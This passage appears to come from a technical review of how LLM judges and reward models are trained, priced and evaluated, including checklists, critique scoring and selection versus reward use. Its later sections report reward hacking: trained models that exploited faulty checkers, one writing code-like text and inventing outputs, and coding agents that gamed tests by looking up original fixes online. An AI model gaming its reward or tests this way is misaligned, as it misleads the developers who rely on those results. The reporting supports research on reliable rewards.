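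The judge also learns nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning when all eight of its verdicts are wrong. Random guessing would fail eight times in a row on only 0.4% of pairs, so something consistently misleads the judge on most such pairs. EnGRICH gives the judge one of its failed critiques, together with the checklist and marks, and asks for a revision without revealing the right verdict. If the revised critique reaches that verdict, it replaces the failed one, and the judge is trained on it as though it had been written without help.

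The checklist writer keeps training alongside the judge, which works without it once training ends. The writer is rewarded more when its checklists give higher scores to critiques with the right verdict than to those with the wrong one. For the 12,000 items with human critiques, its checklists should also rank critiques with the same verdict in the order that the human-based checklist gives. The other 48,000 items have no such check, so the writer could be rewarded there for a checklist point that predicts the verdict but isn't the real reason for it.

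Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves from the same starting models. The averages cover all seven benchmarks.

| Training | Human critiques | Total pairs | Qwen3-4B average | Gemma3-12B average | RM-Bench, Qwen and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 69.9, 65.8 |
| SFT on human critiques | 12,000 | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 65.1, 66.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on labels | 0 | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 | 73.8, 72.6 |
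| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 73.6, 71.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 12,000 | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 74.0, 71.9 |
| EnGRICH | 12,000 | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 | 75.1, 74.7 |

EnGRICH scored about 3 points higher than reinforcement learning on labels alone, but RM-NLHF did no better than label-only training overall. RC-GRPO nearly matched label-only training with a fifth of the pairs.

The advantage was smaller on RM-Bench, at 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Gemma. Qwen's largest gains were on instruction following and writing quality, where a good critique has to weigh several qualities. There is less evidence for the method in mathematics, where one wrong step can decide the verdict.

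The human critiques were not enough by themselves, and most of the benefit depended on adapting the checklists to the larger set. When the researchers stopped training the checklist writer after it had learned from the human critiques, the averages fell to 66.2 for Qwen and 66.7 for Gemma, about the level of label-only training. When they used checklists for only the 12,000 items with human critiques, the averages were 67.2 and 67.4. The researchers also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000, and both verdicts and critiques improved as the number grew.

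With the checklist reward, the judges' critiques also became more like those of the human annotators. GPT-5.5 compared the judge's main arguments with the annotator's whenever the judge's verdict was right. It found poor agreement (an F1 of 0.5 or less) in 28% of cases for the Qwen judge and 17% for the Gemma judge, compared with 34% and 26% without the reward. Two people can give different good reasons for the same choice, so poor agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning is bad. But they should usually agree on an objective mathematical error, so measuring agreement on mathematics alone would be more informative.

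### Checking critiques without human examples

Sun and colleagues took another approach with DeCert, which treats a critique as a certificate for its verdict and checks whether it holds up. It needs labels but no human critiques. For each of about 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, GPT-4o wrote three critiques and Qwen3-8B wrote five. Other models then scored them on three measures:

- *Soundness* is low if a claim about the answers is false or a conclusion doesn't follow. A conclusion can't be more reliable than the weakest claim on which it rests.
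- *Coverage* measures how many of the important differences between the answers the critique mentions. GPT-4o-mini lists these differences without seeing the critique.
- *Decision support* measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the scores for soundness, coverage and decision support, so a critique that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The critique that accepted the five-minute figure scored 0.23 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1 for decision support, which gives 0.49 overall. Another critique reached the same verdict but identified the faulty conversion, and it scored 0.98.

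When the critiques of a pair reach different verdicts, DeCert creates a DPO item from the best and worst critiques, always ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. When all the verdicts are right, it creates an item only if the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO items were of this second type, which a filter based on verdicts could not produce.

In mathematics, the decision-support measure would penalise a critique for addressing only correctness. For science and code, correctness has a weight of 0.40, and the other 0.60 goes to instruction following, completeness and clarity. The formula counts any criterion the critique doesn't settle as if it favoured the other answer. A critique that proves one solution wrong and stops there therefore has a margin of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which converts to a score of 0.40. If it adds that the solutions tie on everything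 else, the score rises to 0.70. A mathematician would consider the first critique complete, so anyone adapting DeCert to mathematics should probably let correctness decide the verdict.

To test the measures, Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 critiques in known ways. The overall score fell in 90% of cases when they inserted invented evidence and in 92% when they reversed the verdict, but in only 67% when they removed key issues. It also fell in about a fifth of cases when they added true but irrelevant details. The lists of important differences are a weak point, since GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues in the human reference on 500 human-annotated items, and GPT-4o did only slightly better.

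Even so, the resulting judges did better than those trained on the same source data with only verdicts to rank the critiques.

| Judge | Ranking of critiques | RM-Bench | RM-Bench mathematics | JudgeBench | JudgeBench mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdicts only | 63.3 | 59.0 | 39.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeCert | 67.0 | 60.9 | 42.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts only | 73.5 | 69.8 | 48.3 | 64.3 |
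| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2 | 70.9 | 52.0 | 64.3 |

The JudgeBench columns give consistent accuracy. For the Llama judge, Sun and colleagues also isolated the items in which both critiques had the right verdict. Adding these items to verdict-only training raised consistent accuracy on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%. Some of this gain may come from having more training items.

The choice of formula made a surprisingly large difference. When the researchers averaged the three measures instead of multiplying them, consistent accuracy on RM-Bench was 43.0%, lower than with verdict-only training. Yet the two formulas had detected damaged critiques at rates within 5 points of each other for every type of damage. Such a large difference between such similar formulas suggests that results vary considerably between training runs, so the gains in the table may be less certain than they look.

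DeCert and EnGRICH have not been compared on the same models and data, so it isn't clear whether human critiques are worth their cost when a model can check critiques directly. For mathematics, DeCert's gains in verdict accuracy were at most 2 points, and one judge did slightly worse on JudgeBench. A developer who needs only verdicts on mathematical solutions has little reason so far to pay for better critiques. Better critiques are more worth paying for when a student will read them or a model will use them to revise a solution, because a false explanation can then do harm even when the verdict is right.

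## How much data is needed and what it costs

OPC-R1-8B learned to judge proofs from 1,733 human-graded examples, while the Qwen team trained its released judges on about 1.5 million machine-labelled solutions. Both approaches produced good judges for their size, so the number of examples is hard to interpret without knowing the task, the quality of the labels and the starting model.

### FARE's 2.5 million examples

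Xu and colleagues trained the FARE judges on 2.5 million examples, which cover all five judging tasks from the first section.

About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. Some have human labels, such as the HelpSteer ratings of chat answers, and others were labeled by a model (ActPRM) or formal tools (FoVer). The researchers also converted data made for other purposes. SWERank, for example, is meant for training search models to find the part of a program that needs editing. They turned it into correct-or-incorrect questions about whether a given function is relevant to a requested change.

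The existing data had few examples of checking a single answer and lacked questions from recent, difficult reasoning sets. Its pairs were mostly about chat. The other 1.1 million examples were synthetic, made to fill these gaps. For generate-then-grade, twelve models from six families answered each question up to 20 times, and the researchers varied the prompts and randomness to get a wider range of answers. For tool use, programs altered correct function calls to introduce errors, such as a missing argument or the wrong type of input.

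Pairs make up a third of the finished mixture, and grading makes up the smallest share. Training followed the rejection-sampling loop from the previous section, with 50,000 examples per round for the 8B judge and 250,000 for the 20B judge. Larger rounds save time because the researchers reload the updated model less often. One pass through the data would take 50 rounds for the smaller judge and 10 for the larger one, and each judge would write about 10 million critiques.

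The table compares each judge with the model it started from. It also includes the standard release of Qwen3-8B, without its long reasoning mode.

| Test | 8B start | FARE-8B | Standard Qwen3-8B | 20B start (gpt-oss-20B) | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 | 38.3 | 63.5 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 48.3 | 55.7 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, both orders | 40.6 | 51.1 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
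| When2Call, both orders | 59.7 | 80.3 | 64.8 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| PPE Correctness, one order | 60.5 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench, one order | 78.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| VerifyBench-Hard, with a reference | 72.6 | 78.4 | 70.9 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

FARE-8B gained 25 points at locating errors, but its starting model was unusually weak. Xu and colleagues considered the standard Qwen3-8B over-trained, so they took the base version and briefly trained it on critiques from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Compared with prompting the standard model, FARE-8B scores 6.8 points higher on ProcessBench and about a point lower on two of the pairwise tests. FARE-20B's gain of 10.5 points is easier to interpret because its starting model is the one a developer would otherwise use.

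A larger model is sometimes an alternative to more data. With reasoning set to low, the untuned gpt-oss-120B scored 83.5 on ProcessBench, about the same as FARE-20B. It scored 70.3 on JudgeBench, six points higher than FARE-20B.

The gains on When2Call, which tests when a model should use an outside tool, probably overstate the general benefit. The training mixture includes preference pairs from the same project, so the judges were trained on that kind of question.

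FARE's error-location training data came entirely from ActPRM and FoVer, neither of which relies on human step labels. The human-labelled chat data may have helped indirectly, but FARE evidently gained 10.5 points on ProcessBench without needing people to mark steps.

### Less order bias, and what the experiments leave open

Xu and colleagues also tracked how often the judges chose the same answer when shown a pair in either order. Across the five pairwise tests, this rate rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for the 8B judge and from 77.8% to 82.9% for the 20B judge. It rose steadily during FARE-8B's training, and more steeply in an earlier run that started from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

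Better consistency probably explains some of the gains in the table. FARE-8B improved by 7 to 21 points on the three tests that show each pair of answers in both orders, but by only 1 and 3 points on the two that show each pair once. FARE-20B shows the same pattern. The tests also cover different subjects, so order bias may not fully explain the difference. A developer who mainly wants to reduce order bias could first try balancing which answer comes first in training, which is cheaper.

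These curves come from a single run, in which later versions of the judge had both seen more examples and been through more rounds of learning from their own improved critiques. The researchers would have needed to train separate judges on, say, 100,000, 500,000 and 2.5 million examples with the same mix of tasks to isolate the effect of size. Isolating the effect of variety would have required changing the number of sources while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

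The FARE experiments varied only the share of direct judgements, the order of the examples and the treatment of gpt-oss's private reasoning. They did not compare human with synthetic labels. FARE therefore shows that a large, mixed dataset can train a good judge with a simple method, but it gives no evidence that 2.5 million examples were necessary or that removing the human-labelled part would have made the judge worse.

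One follow-up experiment suggests that a small amount of relevant data can help as much as a large general mixture. FARE-20B scored 11.7 points higher than gpt-oss-20B on a test of judging which of two sets of test cases for a program is better. Training FARE-20B on 15,000 more pairs about code raised its score by another 10.5 points. The second gain may have depended on the first; the researchers did not check this by training gpt-oss-20B on the 15,000 pairs alone.

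### A judge that levelled off at 3,000 examples

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested dataset size directly and found that their judge needed very little data. Another model first writes criteria for each pair, so the judge does not have to determine what matters in the comparison.

1. A large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, analyses both answers in a training pair and quotes the passages that support its analysis.
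2. From the differences, it writes a short list of criteria that explain the known preference.
3. It judges the pair again using these criteria, and the researchers discard the list if the verdict is wrong.
4. An 8-billion-parameter model learns to write such criteria for new pairs.
5. Another 8-billion-parameter model learns to judge pairs by the criteria, using critiques from the teacher.

In one example, a user asks for an executive summary. One answer is short and complete, while the other is long, neatly formatted and cut off mid-sentence. Qwen3-8B chose the long answer when it judged without criteria. The criteria writer then specified that the summary must be complete and have no unrequested headings, and the judge chose the short one.

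The researchers varied the amount of training data separately for the model that writes criteria and the model that judges. An untrained judge averaged 85.6 on three pairwise benchmarks when it used criteria from a writer trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0 when the writer was trained on 12,000. When the judge was trained, it improved clearly between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then stayed about level up to 20,000.

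There was not much left for the judge to learn. The main experiments used 3,000 examples for each model and produced these averages:

| Version, all based on Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 76.4 |
| Criteria written without first analysing the two answers | 79.0 |
| Full method, judge not fine-tuned | 85.8 |
| Full method, judge fine-tuned | 87.0 |

The criteria added 9.4 points and fine-tuning the judge added 1.2, so the plateau is partly because there was little room for improvement. The criteria writer is also given both answers, so it does much of the judging when it writes the criteria. To specify that a summary must not stop in mid-sentence, for example, it must first detect that one of them does. The full system needs 6,000 examples and a very capable teacher.

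The training pairs came from a collection covering general chat, science and medicine. Writing the right criterion for a long proof might require first finding the wrong step, which is the difficult part, so the result is a better guide to judging chat than to judging mathematics.

### Gains that continued to 720,000 pairs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, found no such early plateau. Their judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. Citation counts provide the labels, so nobody had to write or check them. The team made 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, from 2.1 million papers.

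They trained the judges by reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model wrote eight critiques with verdicts, and each right verdict earned a reward of 1. Training added 19 points to Qwen3-4B's consistent accuracy, which reached 77.3%. Qwen3-30B gained 13 points and reached 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 81.6%. During training, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs:

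A(n) ≈ a + b log₂ n

Here n is the number of pairs, and b is the gain in accuracy from doubling n. If the rule holds, going from 90,000 to 180,000 pairs adds as much accuracy as going from 360,000 to 720,000, so each equal gain requires twice as much additional data as the one before.

Tong and colleagues also trained judges on only the 75,530 computer science pairs, about a tenth of the data, to see whether the skill carried over to other fields. The results are also a rough test of how the size and variety of the training data affect accuracy. The table shows consistent accuracy on the same test, which covers all fields.

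| Starting model | Untrained | Computer science pairs only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1 | 68.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 72.2 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 |

The other 645,000 pairs helped Qwen3-4B mainly in the fields they came from. Its accuracy rose by 3.2 points on computer science but 13.5 points on physics, which accounts for 83% of the full dataset. This suggests that new kinds of examples helped more than additional examples of the same kind.

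The two largest Qwen2.5 models gained almost nothing from the extra data, in physics or overall. This is hard to reconcile with the general logarithmic rule that the researchers drew from the two Qwen3 runs. Perhaps these models already knew enough physics and only had to learn how to make the comparison.

Some of the early improvement had little to do with science. Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 5.3%, far below chance, so it must usually have been choosing by position. It could not have reached 61.9% without losing most of that bias.

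### Why the amounts differ

One obvious difference is that Liu and colleagues trained a judge for one task and gave it the criteria, while FARE had to learn five tasks in several subjects. A million examples of comparing chat answers would not necessarily teach a judge to locate the first wrong step. For a developer who needs only one task, the part of FARE's training mixture that covers that task is a fairer comparison than the whole mixture.

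Noisy labels also increase the amount of data needed. If a share ε of two-way labels is wrong at random, a common approximation is that a model needs

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many examples to learn equally well. With 5% wrong labels, the rate Dekoninck and colleagues estimated for their graders, the factor is 1.2. With 30%, it is 6.25. Citations are a noisy label. Tong and colleagues accepted a training pair if one paper had 26 citations and the other 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so some of their 720,000 pairs were probably needed just to average out the noise. More data does not correct systematic errors, such as the false approvals that roll-outs produce when a model recovers from a wrong step.

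A stronger starting model usually has less to learn, as a comparison of the standard Qwen3-8B with FARE's weak starting version shows. To improve, it may have to get better at finding errors, whereas a weak model can improve quickly by learning to follow the output format and ignore the order of the answers.

The training method may matter too. Liu and colleagues' judge imitated one teacher critique per pair, and imitation may stop helping once the judge has learned how the teacher applies criteria. Reinforcement learning lets a judge try several lines of reasoning on each pair and learn which ones succeed. That could explain the continuing gains on citations and the 13-point gain OPC-R1-8B made with only 1,733 labels. This is a hypothesis, because no study has compared the two methods at several dataset sizes on the same judging task.

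### What the same money buys

Human and synthetic labels differ in cost by a factor of about 100, so price matters as much as quantity. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues at Georgia Tech compared the two at equal budgets in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). They trained models to answer chat messages and summarise posts, not to judge reasoning.

The researchers estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, counting only the workers' pay. They based this figure on a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. They repeated the analysis with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and their conclusions did not change.

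For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations with two alternative final answers. Qwen3-32B then compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the majority result became the label. A chat pair cost $0.0102 and a summary pair $0.0194. $1,000 would buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic chat pairs.

Judging accounted for nearly all of the cost of the synthetic data. For the chat data, writing the conversations cost $15.56 and comparing the answers cost $1,052.67. On average, 92% of the 32 votes agreed with the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label and reduced the price of a pair to about $0.0005.

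The team trained three open base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with SFT and then DPO. They spent between $100 and $1,000 on each kind of data, and also tried $13,000 of human data. Each model's score was the share of 2,048 test prompts for which gpt-oss-20B preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| | Synthetic data | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Most of the gain came within a few hundred dollars, followed by a plateau or decline | Little gain up to $1,000; at $13,000, better than the best synthetic result for two of three models |
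| Summaries | Most of the gain came within $100 | Below the best synthetic result for all three models, even at $13,000 |

Extra synthetic data sometimes hurt performance. Olmo's win rate on chat fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that data from one small generator and one labelling model soon stops adding new information.

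A little human data could also make a model worse. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B won 41% of the summary comparisons. After training on 230 human pairs ($300), it won 20%. It needed about 6,000 pairs ($7,800) to return to its original level, and with 12,000 pairs it reached 53%.

The advantage of synthetic data came from its lower price. The 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000, over 100 times as much as a similar number of synthetic chat pairs, which cost $100. But two of the three models did better on chat with those human pairs than with any amount of synthetic data, so human chat labels seem to have been at least as good per pair for those models.

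Human sources also varied greatly in quality. HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared answers from AI assistants under written guidelines, kept improving the models as the budget grew. SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores, left every model worse than before training. The $1.30 estimate is probably too low for HelpSteer3, because its annotators also wrote explanations and its items average 1,052 tokens, nearly six times as long as those in Anthropic's chat data.

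No mixture of human and synthetic pairs had a higher average score than the best result from a single source. The researchers divided $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human pairs because even 1% of the money buys more synthetic pairs than the other 99% buys human ones. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures scored between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

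This result applies to simply pooling the data. Driss and colleagues got their best result from a mixture, but only after learning a weight for each pair.

### What carries over to judges of reasoning

The early gains in the Georgia Tech study are probably larger than the gains from training a judge would be. The researchers started from base models, two of which could barely summarise, so the first few thousand examples taught them what an answer should look like. Developers normally build judges from models that already follow instructions and judge reasonably well.

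The evaluation may also have favoured synthetic data, since one language model labelled the training pairs and another chose the winners. On 50 summary comparisons, the evaluating model agreed with the two human annotators 78% and 66% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 60% of the time. When people disagree that often, a model's consistent preference can be mistaken for a difference in quality. The standard for judging mathematical solutions is more definite, and a program can check many final answers almost for free.

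Of the figures for chat data, the price of human labels is the least applicable to reasoning. A crowdworker can compare two chat answers for $1.30, but an expert needs much longer to mark an Olympiad proof. A human label for reasoning can therefore cost thousands of times as much as a synthetic one, compared with about 100 times for chat.

The plateau is more likely to carry over. FARE's developers used 12 generators to avoid relying on one, but many judging datasets still depend on a single labelling model. Once a judge has learned the patterns in that model's labels, more of them mostly repeat the same information, including the same mistakes. The problem with SHP also has a parallel in mathematics, where a human-labelled set may use a different standard from the one the judge must apply.

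### A $1,000 budget for a reasoning judge

The following estimate covers only the production of labelled solutions. It excludes the cost of training and the developer's own time, and it rests on these assumptions:

- The problems and their final answers are free, because they come from existing collections.
- A problem is 100 tokens long, and a solution has ten steps of 60 tokens each.
- An 8-billion-parameter model writes the solutions and roll-outs. It costs $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.08 per million written.
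- Each step gets eight roll-outs. Averaged over the ten steps, a roll-out reads 430 tokens and writes 270.
- A 32-billion-parameter model marks each solution once, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 4,000. It costs $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written.
- An expert earns $40 an hour and takes 20 minutes to grade a solution or proof. A second expert grades 10% of them.

The token prices are the commercial rates that Banerjee and colleagues used. The share of double grading comes from the Open Proof Corpus. Its judges averaged about 15 gradings a day, which would take five hours at 20 minutes each. The hourly pay and the token counts are guesses.

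Under these assumptions, roll-outs for one solution cost

10 × 8 × (430 × $0.05 + 270 × $0.08) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0034

The table adds the small cost of writing the solution to every machine-made label.

| How the solution gets its label | Cost per solution | Solutions for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A program compares the final answer with the key | $0.00005 | 19 million |
| The 32B model marks the steps once | $0.0027 | 370,000 |
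| Eight roll-outs from each step | $0.0035 | 286,000 |
| Roll-outs and marking agree (40% pass) | $0.015 | 65,000 |
| An expert gives one verdict | $14.67 | 68 |
| Experts label every step at Hard2Verify's pace | $100 | 10 |

At this price, the Open Proof Corpus's 1,733 training proofs would cost about $25,000, and the 292 test proofs another $4,300. Grading more of the proofs twice raises the price. If about 40% were graded twice, as in Ma and colleagues' work, $1,000 would cover only 53 proofs. These figures leave out the coordinator and the software developer who also worked on the Open Proof Corpus.

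Labelling solutions with roll-outs costs nearly the same here as having a model mark them, so price is little reason to choose roll-outs. When the Qwen team compared the two methods on identical solutions, the model trained on the marked solutions was also better at finding errors.

Longer solutions make roll-outs far more expensive. Yang, He and colleagues needed about 23,040 GPU-hours to label roughly a million steps with roll-outs. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $35,000, or 3.5 cents a step, 100 times the price per step in the table. At that price, $1,000 would cover 2,900 solutions instead of 286,000. Model marking is less sensitive to length because the marker reads each solution only once. A 10,000-token solution would roughly double the cost of marking, to half a cent.

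One way to divide the $1,000 is to spend $270 on having the 32B model mark 100,000 solutions, $36 on having the 8B model write four 500-token training critiques of each, and $689 on having experts grade 47 solutions. Synthetic labels are so cheap that most of the money can go to checking them.

The 47 expert grades are too few to train on, but a developer can use them to check a labelling model. If the model's verdicts match the experts' on 90% of them, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. That is small enough to rule out a labeller that is wrong a third of the time, but too large to choose between two good ones. For competition mathematics, a developer can first use ProcessBench's 3,400 human-marked solutions, which are free, and save the experts for material that public datasets don't cover.

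Computing often costs more than labels. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours for all their experiments. At an assumed 50 cents an hour, that is about $4,800, compared with $3,200 for both of their synthetic datasets. Tong and colleagues used 128 high-end processors at a time for their largest judges. A developer who plans several training runs may save more by testing on small samples first than by finding cheaper labels.

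Most proofs have no final answer that a program or a roll-out can check, so they need a different budget. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave cheap open models a reference proof and a human marking scheme. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost.

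The cheap labels still contained many errors. On the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, even when Grayzel accepted only proofs that all three cheap judges passed, people had rejected about one in seven of them. A majority vote accepted more of the valid proofs but also more of the bad ones. The unanimous rule is better for training a strict judge.

With this method, experts mainly write the marking schemes, and one scheme works for every proof of the same problem. If an expert takes an hour to write one, $1,000 pays for 25 problems. Having a model draft the schemes could lower the cost per problem, since Ma and colleagues' experts found about 85% of Gemini's schemes reasonable. If checking a draft takes 15 minutes, the same budget covers 100 problems, not counting the cost of the model's drafts and grading.

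## Testing the finished judge in use

Developers train most judges either to choose among sampled solutions or to supply the reward for training another model. Accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well a judge will do either job. In the Qwen team's comparison, the judge that led on ProcessBench came third in best-of-8 selection. The mismatch can be worse when a judge supplies the reward. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three pairwise benchmarks differ by at most 0.6 points. Each was used to train a chat model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

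### False acceptance and false rejection

One reason is that accuracy combines two mistakes with different costs. A false acceptance passes a wrong solution, and a false rejection turns away a right one. Let a be the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and r the share of right solutions that it rejects. If the solver is right with probability p and the developer keeps every accepted solution, the share of kept solutions that are right is

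p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose a solver is right 10% of the time. A lenient judge accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones, while a strict judge accepts only 1% of wrong solutions but rejects half of the right ones. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the lenient judge scores 90% and the strict judge 74.5%. But when they judge this solver's output, half of the solutions the lenient judge accepts are wrong, compared with about 15% for the strict judge.

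The strict judge needs many solutions to choose from. With 100 attempts at each problem, it almost always keeps a correct one. With four attempts, it does so for only 19% of problems, compared with 31% for the lenient judge.

The Qwen team reached the same conclusion in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents. False acceptances matter most when a developer has many candidates and trains on the accepted ones, but false rejections also matter when candidates are scarce. For reinforcement learning, the judge must rank solutions consistently and give them different scores.

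To compare these abilities, the team asked four models to score attempts at writing whole programs from a description. There were 104 tasks with up to four attempts each, and the programs' original tests served as approximate ground truth. A score of at least 8 counted as a pass.

| Judge | Chose the best attempt | Average test score of passed attempts | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.615 | 139 |
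| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.595 | 129 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.610 | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.611 | 118 |

DeepSeek was 13 points worse than Qwen 3.7 Plus at choosing the best attempt, but slightly better at filtering. That small lead is probably due to chance, since it disappears when the pass mark is 7 or 9. Still, DeepSeek's much weaker choosing seems to have had almost no effect on its filtering.

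The team then fine-tuned a model on the 9,139 attempts that passed the judge's filter, which raised its score from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on the same number of attempts chosen at random raised it to 21.6, and training on all 19,050, without the judge, raised it to 24.8. The rejected attempts were evidently still useful, although scores in the run on all attempts varied by up to 3.6 points between checkpoints, so its lead is uncertain.

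### How mistakes affect a reward

In reinforcement learning, a right solution earns an average reward of 1 − r and a wrong one earns a. The usual methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so what drives learning is the difference:

J = 1 − a − r

J is 0.80 for the lenient judge and 0.49 for the strict one, so the lenient judge would be the better reward if their mistakes were random, although the strict one was the better filter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that random ones mostly slow learning down. False acceptances still do slightly more harm than false rejections. In a coding experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

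Real judges make systematic mistakes, and a model in training can learn to avoid or trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to a perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format. Training was slower but ended at about the same level.

False acceptances did lasting damage. With a perfect checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because almost every attempt earned the reward, which left little to learn from. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model had learned to write code-like text and invent its output. The rate of false acceptances at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, since a rare mistake can become common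 during training if it earns the reward.

A model can't exploit every false acceptance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) investigates test suites for code that repeatedly pass wrong programs on particular tasks. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Presumably the model learned no exploit that worked across tasks.

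The Qwen team's coding agents found such tricks, including looking up the original fix online. When the team penalised these tricks during training, the share of test tasks the agent passed by using them fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it passed without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

False rejections do the most harm on hard problems. In the review by Gupta and Joshi, one judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, with a 10% chance of solving it each time. The model learns nothing from the problem unless at least one correct answer is rewarded. It has a 57% chance of producing a correct answer, but only a 34% chance of having one rewarded by that judge.

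For reinforcement learning, a developer should first look for false acceptances that the model being trained could learn to trigger, then for false rejections on hard problems, and then at the judge's overall error rate.

### FARE as a selector

Xu and colleagues tested the FARE judges on sets of ten solutions from four solvers. The judge compared solutions in pairs, without writing critiques, and its final choice counted as the solver's answer. The table shows four of the results, alongside the solver's score from a single answer and the score it would get if the judge always chose the best solution.

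| Problems and solver | Single answer | FARE-8B | FARE-20B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| CHAMP, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 34.1 | 44.1 | 60.0 |
| CHAMP, Qwen2.5-32B | 75.2 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| CHAMP, Qwen2.5-72B | 71.5 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 85.6 |

On MATH, the 20B judge achieved 91% of the possible improvement for Llama-3.1-8B. FARE's training data included MATH problems and solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, although the researchers tried to remove overlaps with the tests. On CHAMP, another set of competition problems, which was not among the training sources, the judge achieved 48% of the possible improvement for the same solver.

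The 8B judge made the solver worse in 5 of 24 combinations of solver and test, though never with Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest solver. The largest loss was on CHAMP, where Qwen2.5-32B's score fell from 75.2% to 70.0%. When the solver is strong, the judge has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. Perfect selection would have raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by 10.4 points. If a judge achieved half of that gain, spoiling about 7% of the answers that were already right would cancel it. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems, the judge would have to spoil about 53%. A judge can therefore help one solver and harm another even if it is equally accurate with both.

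Fixed tests can also understate the benefit of training. FARE-20B and its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, were less than 7 points apart on each of the four pairwise tests outside tool use. When each model wrote critiques and chose among Llama-3.1-8B's MATH solutions, FARE-20B reached 49.9 and gpt-oss-20B reached 29.8.

Xu and colleagues compared selection with a single answer. A developer should also compare selection with a majority vote over the ten final answers. Majority voting beat all four judges in the Qwen team's first best-of-8 comparison.

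### FARE as a reward

For the reward test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from mathematics, science and other subjects. FARE checked whether the model's final answer to each question matched the reference answer. After training, the model's average score on six benchmarks was 8.8% higher with FARE-8B than with string matching, which compares the answers as text, and 14.1% higher with FARE-20B. These are relative gains. The average with FARE-20B was 45.2, which implies about 39.6 with string matching, a difference of 5.6 points.

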